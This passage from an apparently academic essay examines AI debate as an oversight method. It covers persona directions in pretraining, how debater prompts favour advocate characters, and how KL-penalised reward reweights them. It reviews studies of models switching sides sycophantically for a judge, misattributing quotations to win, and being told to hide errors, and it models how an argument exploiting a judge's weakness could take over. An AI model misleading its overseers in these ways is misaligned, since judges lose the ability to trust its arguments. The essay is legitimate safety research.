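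To test the second part of the hypothesis, which concerns the corpus, Joshi and colleagues built two corpora of equations and trained small transformers on them from scratch. Each equation was tagged with the agent that produced it, and every made-up operator had a true and a false meaning. In the first corpus, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the second, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so none was reliable in general. Probes trained on half the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better in models trained on the first corpus, and gave erratic results in models trained on the second.

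In a further test, the model saw some agents use three operators and had to predict their answers for a fourth. When the corpus contained a truthful group, the model predicted true answers for agents that had been truthful on the first three operators and false answers for agents that had been untruthful. Without such a group, it predicted a false answer for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about the fourth operator. Both corpora included true answers for every operator, but only the corpus with a truthful group had the same agents giving true answers for all of them.

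Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the model computes one answer or two. Just before the model answered, probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever type of agent was speaking. Probes for unrelated answers did far worse. In this small model, a change of character only changes which of two available answers the model gives. Real text is harder because it rarely begins with a tag that identifies the writer.

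### Expert style or truth

Joshi and colleagues concede that the features behind the truthful persona may be spurious. A model might learn only that reliable writers sound like experts, and so accept a false claim as true when it is written in an expert style. A debater could then sound truth-seeking while arguing for any claim, true or false.

Two groups of experiments support this objection. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with each version of the facts written in a different style. Neither version was true, so any preference between them had to come from the style. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 64% of comparisons, to newspaper style than to social media style in 61%, and to correct spelling than to poor spelling in 60%. The preference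 for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel. Across a family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of true and false statements and trained new probes on the altered text. On plain statements, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. In all four model families, separation got worse as typos, inverted word order or translation into French and Spanish made the statements less like ordinary training text. A French translation is no less expert than its English original, so these results suggest that separation depends on familiar wording in general, and expert style may be one kind of familiar wording.

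Style may matter to a model because it predicts whether a text will agree with the rest of the corpus, and a model can learn such agreement from other cues. The toy corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues contains no stylistic cues, yet their models learned to separate true from false. They also found a related effect in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

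*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) removed style in a different way, by marking reliability with meaningless strings of letters. The experimenters gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions stating which alias belonged to whom. One string preceded definitions that fitted the other training data, and a second preceded definitions that contradicted it. In later training both strings preceded correct definitions, but the model absorbed new ones more readily after the first string. The difference was small, and in one test a string the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, which the experimenters could not explain.

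Li and colleagues found the same pattern with invented newspapers. When neutral texts mostly agreed with one group of newspapers, the model came to prefer that group's claims about other people too. They report that this method could even reverse a preference from pretraining. This is good evidence that a model favours formal prose because formal prose has usually agreed with other text.

But text can agree with other text and still be false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov trained models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. The largest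 model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type. These were very small models, and one false rule, which affected only a single step of the solution, received slightly less probability than the correct one. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier explanation after better measurements contradicted it. Even so, the difference between random and consistent errors is a problem for the reply, because a consistent ideology or a well-organised marketing campaign resembles the single false rule more than it resembles random error, unless enough other text contradicts it.

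The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis. Models can infer from context how reliable a writer is likely to be, and how writers are grouped in the corpus affects whether this inference carries over to new subjects. No experiment has shown that the inference tracks truth rather than agreement with most of the related text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) still builds on the hypothesis, proposing that probes aimed at a model's persona may transfer to new data better than probes trained on its raw activations.

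### When trait directions appear in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for characters in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, two model families whose developers release checkpoints saved during training. They tested four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so their prompts described a person instead of giving instructions. One prompt for the evil trait began by describing Alex as someone who acts with intent to cause harm, and a contrasting prompt described a harmless Alex. They kept the continuations that a judge model rated as coherent and in character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation. Adding it to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

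The first vectors appeared very early in pretraining, but the method needs a model that can already write coherent sentences, so a trait may exist even earlier. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), so training kept refining them.

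Base-model vectors still steered the finished OLMo-3, but post-training reduced some of their effects. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer one answer to another, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. In Apertus, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

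Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors for OLMo-3's evil trait from dialogue and from narrative, and each vector worked on the other kinds of text. A persuasive character learned from salesmen in novels might therefore affect how a model writes an essay. However, a direction for one trait does not amount to a whole character. Evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training, so the model may represent them partly together.

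A stable direction also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo-3-32B about 90 mundane facts about Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the model identified him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required it to identify him and then recall another fact, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Ordinary benchmark scores were steady over the same period.

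Wen and colleagues found similar swings when they showed the model obviously true and false claims and then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. At some checkpoints its answers tracked what was true, and at others what sounded true. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. They attribute this to general and shallow patterns competing for a limited number of parameters, where recent training data helps determine which kind prevails. If they are right, the mixture of characters at the start of debate training could depend on which checkpoint a developer chooses.

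### Arguing to win and trying to be right

These experiments sort writers by whether their statements are true. That would not distinguish an honest advocate from a judge who weighs both sides, so none of the experiments separates a persuasive character from a truth-seeking one. A model can separate the two only if writers' selection of evidence varies with features it can detect in the text.

In 1988 the corpus linguist Douglas Biber counted dozens of grammatical features in English texts and grouped those that tend to occur together. One group, which he called "overt expression of persuasion", includes infinitives, conditional clauses, modal verbs such as "will", "should" and "must", and verbs such as "urge" and "recommend". The same kind of pattern would help a model predict text. Markers of candour include hedges ("the data suggest", "probably") and conceded points ("critics are right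 that the sample was small").

All of these markers can mislead. A safety manual is full of "if" and "must" but isn't arguing against anyone. A supplement label says that a pill "may support healthy joints", often because the law requires the hedge. An advocate may concede only the weak objections. A useful measure of candour would therefore have to compare the point a writer concedes with the best contrary evidence available at the time, which can't be done by counting words.

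Human readers recognise persuasive style fairly well. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite short texts to be more or less persuasive. Three annotators then judged which text in each of 2,697 pairs was more persuasive, and by how much. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for clickbait and charity appeals.

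The results were much worse on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people argue in good faith. When models tried to make those posts more persuasive, the annotators' choices matched the instruction no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made the posts difficult. Another possibility is that persuasion in a serious argument depends mostly on the choice of evidence, which rewording does not change. Their definition would miss this because it treats persuasive language as a style, separate from convincing a reader with evidence and logic. Of their sources, the forum is probably the closest to the kind of argument a debate judge sees.

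A model may learn to separate persuasive characters from truth-seeking ones, because sellers and campaigners combine a recognisable style with selective evidence in a very large number of documents, and linking the two can improve the model's predictions. The link is weaker among essayists and lawyers, who often present evidence selectively but in calm prose. A model might therefore learn a distinct salesman character but only one character for everyone who argues in a measured tone, whether they are trying to persuade or to find the truth.

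The method of Moskvoretskii and colleagues could test this. One prompt would describe an Alex who argues to win, and the other an Alex who wants to get the question right. Both would have the same evidence. The experimenters would then need to vary style separately, using excited texts that report all the evidence and calm texts that omit unfavorable evidence. If the resulting direction tracked the omissions in both styles, the model would have a representation of arguing to win. If it tracked only the excitement, the model would have learned just the tone of advertising.

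## What a debate prompt calls up

Before a debater receives any reward, its behaviour depends on the prompt, which usually states who the debater is, what to argue and who will decide the debate. In an idealised base model, the prompt changes each character's weight according to Bayes' rule. But most debaters are chat models, which often behave less like advocates than this calculation suggests.

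### The prompt as evidence about the writer

Under the formula given earlier, a character's prior weight is proportional to its share of the corpus times the probability of the prompt in its text. Each phrase in a prompt is therefore evidence about who is writing, unless every character uses it equally often. A phrase that one character uses far more often than the others can outweigh a large difference in share.

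Suppose courtroom and competitive advocates wrote 2% of an invented corpus, other persuaders such as advertisers wrote 28%, and explainers wrote 70%. If "convince the judge" is 100 times as likely in the advocates' text as in the rest, a prompt containing that phrase weights the three groups in the ratio 200 to 28 to 70. If the prompt also includes an instruction that is 20 times as likely among explainers as among the other two groups, perhaps a request to set out the best evidence on both sides, the ratio becomes 200 to 28 to 1,400.

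| Writers | Share of text | After "convince the judge" | After the further instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom and competitive advocates | 2% | 67% | 12% |
| Other persuaders | 28% | 9% | 2% |
| Explainers | 70% | 23% | 86% |

Advocates make up 2% of the text, but three words in the prompt raise their weight to two-thirds. Adding one more sentence to the prompt reverses most of that increase.

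The second step is less secure than it looks. The factor of 20 has to hold among texts that already contain the first phrase, because, for each character c,

P(both phrases | c) = P(first | c) × P(second | first, c)

In text about judges, advocates also appeal to fairness and truth, as when barristers tell juries that they only want the truth to come out. If the further instruction were only twice as likely among explainers as among advocates after "convince the judge", the explainers' weight would reach 38% and the advocates would keep 54%. A vague appeal to honesty may therefore do little to offset courtroom language. A duty to admit when the other side is right should do more, since few advocates write under one.

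The same numbers show why removing advertising from a corpus may hardly affect a debater. If a filter removes five-sixths of the other persuaders' text, the combined weight of the two persuasive groups after "convince the judge" falls only from 77% to 75%, because nearly all of that weight belongs to the advocates. Removing five-sixths of the advocates' text instead would lower their weight from 67% to 25%.

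A model with these weights would write some arguments as an advocate and others as an explainer, rather than writing every argument in a two-thirds lawyerly style, because after a few sentences its own text shows which kind of writer is speaking. The opponent's statements also become part of the prompt. Suppose both instructions are present and the opponent opens with an attack that is ten times more likely in debates between advocates than in other debates. The advocates' weight then rises from 12% to 58%, and the explainers' falls from 86% to 41%. Two copies of a model could push each other towards arguing like advocates in this way, even if neither started out doing so.

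Chat models complicate this because they are trained to treat a prompt as a request to the Assistant and to carry it out. A chat model might argue one-sidedly because the prompt resembles the start of a courtroom speech, or because it was told to defend one side. These explanations predict different behaviour where the prompt gives no instruction. If genre matters, the debater should also pick up an advocate's other habits, such as overstating its case or keeping quiet about doubts. If it is only following instructions, it should defend its side but otherwise write like the usual Assistant.

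### The wording of real debater prompts

The best-known debater prompts come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued over questions about a science fiction story that the judge had not read. The prompt described the task, the judge's criteria and a system for checking quotations. Its advice for the first round was to give an opening statement for someone who does not know the story, for the second to criticise the opponent, and for the third to rebut. Both debaters received the same prompt except for the answer they had to defend.

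Khan and colleagues chose this wording for its results. They tried out prompts in tournaments before a fixed judge model and kept those that raised the debaters' Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Each debater argued for both right and wrong answers, so a high rating required persuasiveness on either side. This selection resembles a weak form of reward training, with the researchers revising the prompt instead of the model's parameters. A prompt that survives it is already likely to favour whatever persuades that judge.

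Later experiments reused some of these choices. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debaters on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and based its prompts where possible on those of Khan and colleagues. The two sets of results therefore provide little evidence about how debaters would behave under independently written prompts.

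Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) printed their prompts in full in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They cast the model as an "expert debater" who must convince the judge in order "to win the game". The guidelines call for logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding.

Kenton and colleagues took more varied approaches in their 2026 training experiments, in which a critic called Bob attacks Alice's solution to a math problem. The table compares their prompts with Carro and colleagues' prompt.

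| Prompt | Role | Stated aim | If the evidence favours the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater (Carro and colleagues) | Expert debater | Convince the judge and win | Keep defending the assigned or chosen stance |
| Alice, solution | Solver facing "adversarial review" | Solve the problem and convince the judge | No instruction |
| Alice, rebuttal | Expert AI assistant in a debate | Argue as hard as possible against the critique | No instruction |
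| Bob, "Honest Broker" | Honest broker | Serve the truth first, then help the judge | Confirm that the solution is correct |
| Bob, "Incentive-Aligned" | Participant in a debate | Give the strongest evidence against the solution | Do not call it correct; name the part that most needs checking |
| Bob, misaligned | Debater | Lead the judge to the wrong verdict | Lie or invent a flaw |

The "Honest Broker" prompt contains almost the opposite of the competitive wording: "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." It also defines misleading the judge as a failure of the role. In the terms of the invented example, few advocates write under such a duty, so it should be strong evidence for an explainer.

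The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt is harder to classify. If Bob finds no error, he must direct the judge to the most doubtful part of the solution and avoid suggesting that the solution is correct, because he may have missed a mistake. This is reasonable advice to a referee, but it also requires Bob to withhold the fact that he looked for an error and found none, which may be the most useful thing he could tell the judge. A critic who follows the prompt exactly can therefore be a persuasive character, in the sense used here, without saying anything false.

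Alice's prompts differ between her two turns in a debate. In the first, she is a solver whose reasoning must be easy to follow and withstand scrutiny, which a mathematician would recognise as good practice, but the prompt also mentions winning the debate and receiving a reward. In her rebuttal, she is an "expert AI assistant" who must argue against Bob's critique whether or not it is right. The same model can therefore start the two turns with different prior weights on the persuasive and truth-seeking characters. An experimenter who wants to know which character the reward reaches has to measure those weights separately for each turn.

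Some parts of a debater prompt help more than others. Khan and colleagues tested four versions of theirs on 291 questions. They started with a version that left out the scoring criteria, the private thinking steps and a message in which the model confirms its assigned answer, then added these back one at a time. Space for private thinking helped both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo a lot. The confirmation message helped Claude 2.1 by making it concede less. The judge's scoring criteria helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and didn't help GPT-4-Turbo.

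Adding scoring criteria did little, which is hard to explain with a simple genre account because such criteria are a strong sign of a contest. Adding a sentence in the Assistant's own voice, accepting the task, was more effective. The persona selection model offers a possible reason, since a statement that the Assistant has apparently just made is direct evidence about what sort of Assistant is speaking. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the result equally well. The test also measured wins and not character, so it would not have detected a change in a debater's honesty that left its win rate the same.

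### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Most debate experiments assign the debater an answer. Irving and colleagues originally wanted agents to choose what to argue for, so it matters which side a model chooses when its stated goal is to persuade. Carro and colleagues studied this choice with questions that have no agreed answer. They began with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral dilemmas and other scenarios from two earlier datasets and 50 were contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

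Carro and colleagues asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash every question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. This method tests consistency more than belief in any deeper sense, and they call it relatively weak, but it established what each model would say when nobody had asked it to persuade.

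Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge. For every question, the experimenters described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's earlier answer. A model that had put duty above retribution, for example, would face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. In a second version, the prompt mentioned a judge but did not describe the judge.

All four models frequently changed sides when the prompt described a judge with opposing views, but rarely did so without a description. The difference was highly significant in debate and in consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their earlier answers more often as consultants, with no opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often as debaters.

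Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already think. It could also be a sensible strategy. A debater told to persuade a vindictive judge has good reason to defend vengeance, whatever they believe, and can choose that side without saying anything false. A persuasive character, an obedient Assistant and a sycophantic Assistant would all switch, so the choice of side does not show which of them the model is playing.

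The version without a description of the judge is more informative about genre. It contained the same phrases about an expert debater, convincing the judge and winning the game, and the models still mostly chose the side they had taken when asked plainly. If those phrases brought out a character indifferent to its own opinion, the models might have switched sides more often. This evidence is limited, however, because a shrewd advocate who knows nothing about the judge has no reason to switch, and may well expect the judge to share a common opinion.

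Comparing the two roles also gives little evidence that the word "debater" has a strong effect. The consultancy prompt replaced it with "consultant", which suggests a professional adviser. If "debater" reliably brought out a more opportunistic character, all four models should have switched more in debate, but only two did. The roles also differed in whether there was an opponent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the opponent.

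Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates. The experimenters told the debaters about the hostile judge but told the real judge to be objective, so a debater that had switched sides was addressing a fictional judge. In one format, the debaters spoke in turn, and the second speaker won more often, presumably because nobody could answer its last statement. In the other, both debaters submitted arguments at the same time. Each model argued both sides of every question, and the experimenters also swapped the order in which the judge read the arguments.

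In the simultaneous format, o3 had the highest Elo rating at 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88. Carro and colleagues also rated each model separately on debates where it defended its own belief and debates where it argued against that belief. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, in consultancy as well as in debate.

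They take this as support for the claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's opinions could also explain the result. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and favoured the same side in 84.5% of them on average, where coin tosses would give about 58%. Since every model argued both sides, the judge must have responded largely to the positions rather than to who defended them, and Carro and colleagues agree that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Many of the scenarios, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also have an answer most people would accept. If the debaters and the judge shared that answer, the side that matched a debater's belief would win even if the debater argued both sides equally well.

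A surprising result from the study fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. Without being told which was which, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Those arguments also attacked the opponent slightly more.

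The models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs, but their arguments were rated better when they argued against them. Carro and colleagues cite research finding that lying takes people more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular position needs more explanation. A debater can defend refusing a bribe in a sentence, but to defend accepting one it needs special circumstances, examples and an answer to the obvious objection. The quality rater would reward the extra material, while the judge would still vote against bribery. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the judge's opinions beforehand and using questions on which the judge disagrees with the debaters.

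A debater can also argue sincerely for a wrong answer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, consultants chose which answer to defend on questions that had correct answers. Judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A debater that always argues for what it believes can therefore mislead a judge without taking on an advocate's character.

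### Debaters that begin as assistants

Post-training changes the weights that a prompt acts on. Lu and colleagues studied what they call the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely a character resembles the Assistant, and found that a chat model's default character lies near helpful professionals. If post-training made explainers in the invented example 50 times more likely relative to the other two groups, "Convince the judge" would raise the advocates to only about 5%, and explainers would keep 94%.

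Lawyers are helpful professionals too, so being close to helpful professionals does not rule out advocacy. Measuring the same model's position on the axis before and after it reads a debate prompt would show whether the prompt moves it away from its default, and if so, towards which characters. An advocate might turn out to be close to the Assistant, and then the factor of 50 would be far too large.

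The clearest sign of the Assistant in debates is that it gives up. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. In preliminary work with general knowledge and mathematics questions, debaters who could not build a convincing case might concede or point out the subtle errors in their own solutions, and changing the prompt did not solve this. Khan and colleagues attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say promotes honesty, and they expected models trained only to be helpful to debate better.

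Concessions also make debate look more successful than it is. If the debater with the wrong answer always gives up, the judge will be right every time, but only because someone knew in advance which answer was wrong and assigned it. When neither the judge nor the debaters know the answer, a concession is not reliable evidence. Khan and colleagues therefore evaluated their prompts by Elo rating, which drops when a debater concedes, rather than by the judge's accuracy.

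In one trial that is particularly hard to reconcile with a genre account, they gave the debater on the wrong side separate advice on how to deceive. To a base model, such advice should be strong evidence that a deceiver is about to speak. But the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Telling the model openly that it had to mislead someone seems to have brought out the Assistant's reluctance to deceive, and Khan and colleagues advise against it.

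A similar slip occurred early in the 2026 training experiments. Kenton and colleagues instructed the model playing Alice to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and present the solution as genuine. At first it gave wrong answers, as instructed, but often with obvious leaps of logic or careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed the deception, for instance by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Its skill at mathematics did not enable it to deceive well, even though the prompt explained step by step where to place an error and how to conceal it.

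The same models could argue fluently for a wrong answer if the task let them choose from real evidence. This is partly why Khan and colleagues settled on questions about stories. The stories average 7,000 tokens, enough to supply plausible quotations for either side, and debaters seldom conceded. One debate was about what a man called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul says he is researching for a meat company, and the narrator says that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer attributed the narrator's words to Paul. The automatic check confirmed that the quotation appeared in the story but did not check who said it, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

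In another transcript, a consultant had to argue that a character named Conners was angry because a senator had reprimanded him. It first stated the reprimand as fact. A human judge asked twice for the supporting passage, and the consultant eventually acknowledged that the text mentions no direct confrontation but insisted that the context implied one. The judge was not persuaded. An explainer would have said at the outset that the text describes no confrontation, though a determined advocate might never have acknowledged it.

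These are single transcripts that the researchers chose as illustrations, and the Tangier debater may have misread the story. Still, the transcripts suggest that a prompted assistant is willing to select and stretch evidence when it has some, but reluctant to invent evidence when it has none. The distinction between honest and dishonest debaters would miss this pattern. Selecting evidence is the persuasive character's main habit, so a model that is reluctant to lie outright could still begin debate training with plenty of persuasive behaviour for the reward to reinforce.

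The 2026 critic is a less clear case of agreeableness. Kenton and colleagues report that Bob often concedes early in training, but under the default "Honest Broker" prompt, many of these concessions may only be Bob following instructions. A concession would be unduly agreeable only if Alice's solution was wrong and Bob could see why. Reward training later produced the same adversarial critic from either of the two standard prompts.

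### Genre or instruction

None of these experiments separates the effect of genre from the effect of instructions, and none used a base model as a debater. When a prompt for an "expert debater" also includes instructions to win, use rhetoric and never concede, one-sided arguments are not evidence that the word "debater" had any effect of its own. The experiments also don't show what "expert" does, because no comparison removed that word while keeping the rest of the prompt. It might make a model better informed, or only more confident in tone.

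The existing results favour instruction and post-training over genre, though not conclusively. Small changes of wording could have large effects on concessions. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of their consultant prompt, concessions occurred on a further 3% of all questions. Some changes that worked for Claude models failed for GPT models. If prompts acted mainly through genres that every model learns from much the same web text, their effects should transfer between models more reliably. However, the developers did not disclose either family's training data, so differences in pretraining could also explain why some changes did not transfer.

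Assistants may also have seen few debate prompts. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fine-tuning favours answering direct questions over judging debates, because users typically ask a question and expect an answer. The same could be true of taking part in debates. Given an unfamiliar request, a model must rely on its habits as an Assistant and on whatever it learned in pretraining about people who argue before judges. What it learned about such people might then matter most in the parts of a debate that the instructions do not cover.

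A direct test would vary the setting and the rules separately. Half the prompts would place the argument in a courtroom or debate tournament, and half in a scientific review, with the same facts and similar length. Within each half, one version would assign a side and forbid conceding, and the other would ask for the best-supported answer. If the setting matters and not just the rules, the courtroom and tournament prompts should produce more omissions than the review prompts under identical rules. The experimenters could run the same prompts on a base model, written as openings of documents, and on the assistant made from it, to see how much post-training weakens the effect.

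Omissions are easier to measure in debates than in most text, because many debaters write private notes before they argue. Khan and colleagues' prompts already ask debaters to list possible quotations in those notes. An experimenter could ask for the best quotations on both sides, then count how often a debater notes a damaging passage but leaves it out of its public argument. Such an omission is unlikely to be an oversight. If debaters did this more often in the courtroom setting than in the scientific one, under the same rules, the difference would estimate how much the genre alone adds to the persuasive character's prior weight.

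## How reward multiplies the starting weights

A debate prompt gives each character a prior weight, and the judge's reward then changes those weights. In an idealised model, an exact formula describes the change: the reward multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the character's arguments do. The formula gives the weights at which training would end, but a rare character can take a very long time to reach its final weight. Experiments on mathematics problems also show that networks don't always follow the formula.

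### Reweighting arguments and characters

Developers often include a KL penalty in reward training, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from the starting policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes argument y in answer to a given prompt, and let π(y) be the probability after training. The expected reward r(y) is the average reward for y over everything the opponent and the judge might do. With a penalty of strength b, the aim of training is to maximise

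Σ_y π(y) r(y) − b Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a constant λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives

r(y) − b [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

Each argument's starting probability therefore remains a factor in its final probability. If b is large, the exponential is close to 1 for every argument, so the probabilities change little. If b is small, a slight advantage in reward becomes a large advantage in probability.

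As in the earlier formula for text, the starting policy is a mixture of characters, π₀(y) = Σ_c w_c p(y | c), except that w_c is now the prior weight of character c under the prompt. Substituting the mixture into the solution and adding up all the arguments of one character gives its new weight:

w_c* ∝ w_c × E_c[exp(r / b)]

E_c is the average over the arguments that character c writes. The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for the prompt, except that the average of exp(r/b) replaces the prompt's probability.

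Suppose that on one prompt, advocates have a prior weight of 67% and win half of their debates, while explainers have a prior weight of 33% and win 60%. The explainers' weight at the end of training also depends on how the wins are spread over the arguments, because the spread affects the average of exp(r/b). The table gives that final weight for three ways of spreading the wins.

| Penalty strength b | Every argument has its character's win rate | Every argument surely wins or surely loses | A tenth of the advocates' arguments win 90% of the time |
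|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 37% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 37% | under 0.001% |

If all of a character's arguments are equally likely to win, chance decides each debate after the debater has finished writing, perhaps because the judge's vote is partly random. The explainers' ten-point lead in win rate then multiplies their odds by exp(0.1/b), which is 1.1 at b = 1 and 148 at b = 0.02. With a weak enough penalty, that lead is enough to remove the advocates almost completely.

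The result is very different if each argument either always wins or always loses. A winning argument then earns the same reward whether an advocate or an explainer wrote it, so training can only remove the arguments that lose. When they are all gone, 60% of what the explainers used to write remains and 50% of what the advocates used to write, so the odds of an explainer over an advocate have risen by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Weakening the penalty after that has no further effect. The 37% in the table is the probability that an explainer wrote an argument, given that the argument won.

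In the last column, one advocate argument in ten exploits a weakness of the judge and wins 90% of the time. The advocates' other arguments win about 45.6% of the time, which keeps their average at 50%, and every explainer argument still wins 60% of the time. A weak penalty now favours the advocates even though they lose more debates than the explainers. The exponential grows so steeply that the advocates' best tenth outweighs all the other arguments, and at b = 0.02 the debater would write as an explainer about once in 660,000 arguments. When b is small, the outcome depends much more on which character has the best kind of argument than on average win rates. A persuasive character that has found one reliable way to mislead the judge could therefore take over even if its average win rate is low.

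Actual debates probably combine all three cases. A debater can't foresee the opponent's reply, so the outcome of most arguments is uncertain. Averaging several votes by the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, also gives arguments graded rewards, which helps separate reliable tricks from lucky wins. When there is no opponent and the judge model always returns the same verdict on the same text, training is closer to the case of sure wins and losses.

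### What a limited model can keep

The 37% ceiling assumes that training can suppress each losing argument individually. A network may be unable to do this, because it would have to predict which of its arguments will lose. If it can only become more or less of an advocate overall, only each character's average win rate matters, and the result is again the first column of the table.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of this kind of limit in bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the one before. The reward depended only on whether an output was valid. For all eight random base models, validity approached 100% while the variety of outputs collapsed. Another bigram model, fitted to preserve much more of the intended variety, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. A model this simple can't keep all the valid outputs and drop the rest,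 so training seems to have increased validity by reducing variety. Large language models can make far finer distinctions, but a debater may still adopt a winning manner more easily than it can recognise its own losing arguments.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single kind of output to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that training ends with probabilities proportional to reward. If a developer could label each argument by character and apply this to the worked case, explainers would end at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), about 55%, whatever their starting weight. The labelling is the difficult part, because the two characters can write alike.

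A KL penalty guarantees that no character disappears entirely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every option nonzero probability, the optimum under the penalty is unique and also gives every option nonzero probability. The guarantee is weak, because it holds even for a character that appears once in 660,000 arguments.

Raising b preserves more of the starting mixture, but that can include the mixture's faults. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On a planning task, the strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93 on the study's scale, close to the starting policy's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same success measure was only 20.7% with that penalty, compared with 81.6% for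 a method that rehearsed verified solutions. A strong penalty is useful if the starting policy is already good, but it would also keep a debater that starts mostly as an advocate close to that starting point.

### How long a rare character takes to grow

Many training runs use a weak penalty, and some use none. At b = 0.001, a ten-point gap in win rate would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰ if every argument had its character's win rate, so any starting weight a developer could measure would make no difference once training converged. But a run of a few hundred or a few thousand updates may never get close to converging, and then the starting weight matters because it affects how fast the model learns.

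To see how, treat the two characters as two choices, each with an adjustable score, and let the probability of each choice be proportional to the exponential of its score (a softmax). Policy gradient training raises the scores in the direction that increases the average reward fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for a softmax model. With a single decision to make, it says that the score of choice a changes at the rate

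π(a) × A(a)

where A(a) is the win rate of a minus the current average win rate. The factor π(a) is there because the model learns about a choice only as often as it makes it. If p is the explainers' weight and d is their lead in win rate, the formula implies that

dp/dt = 2d p² (1 − p)²

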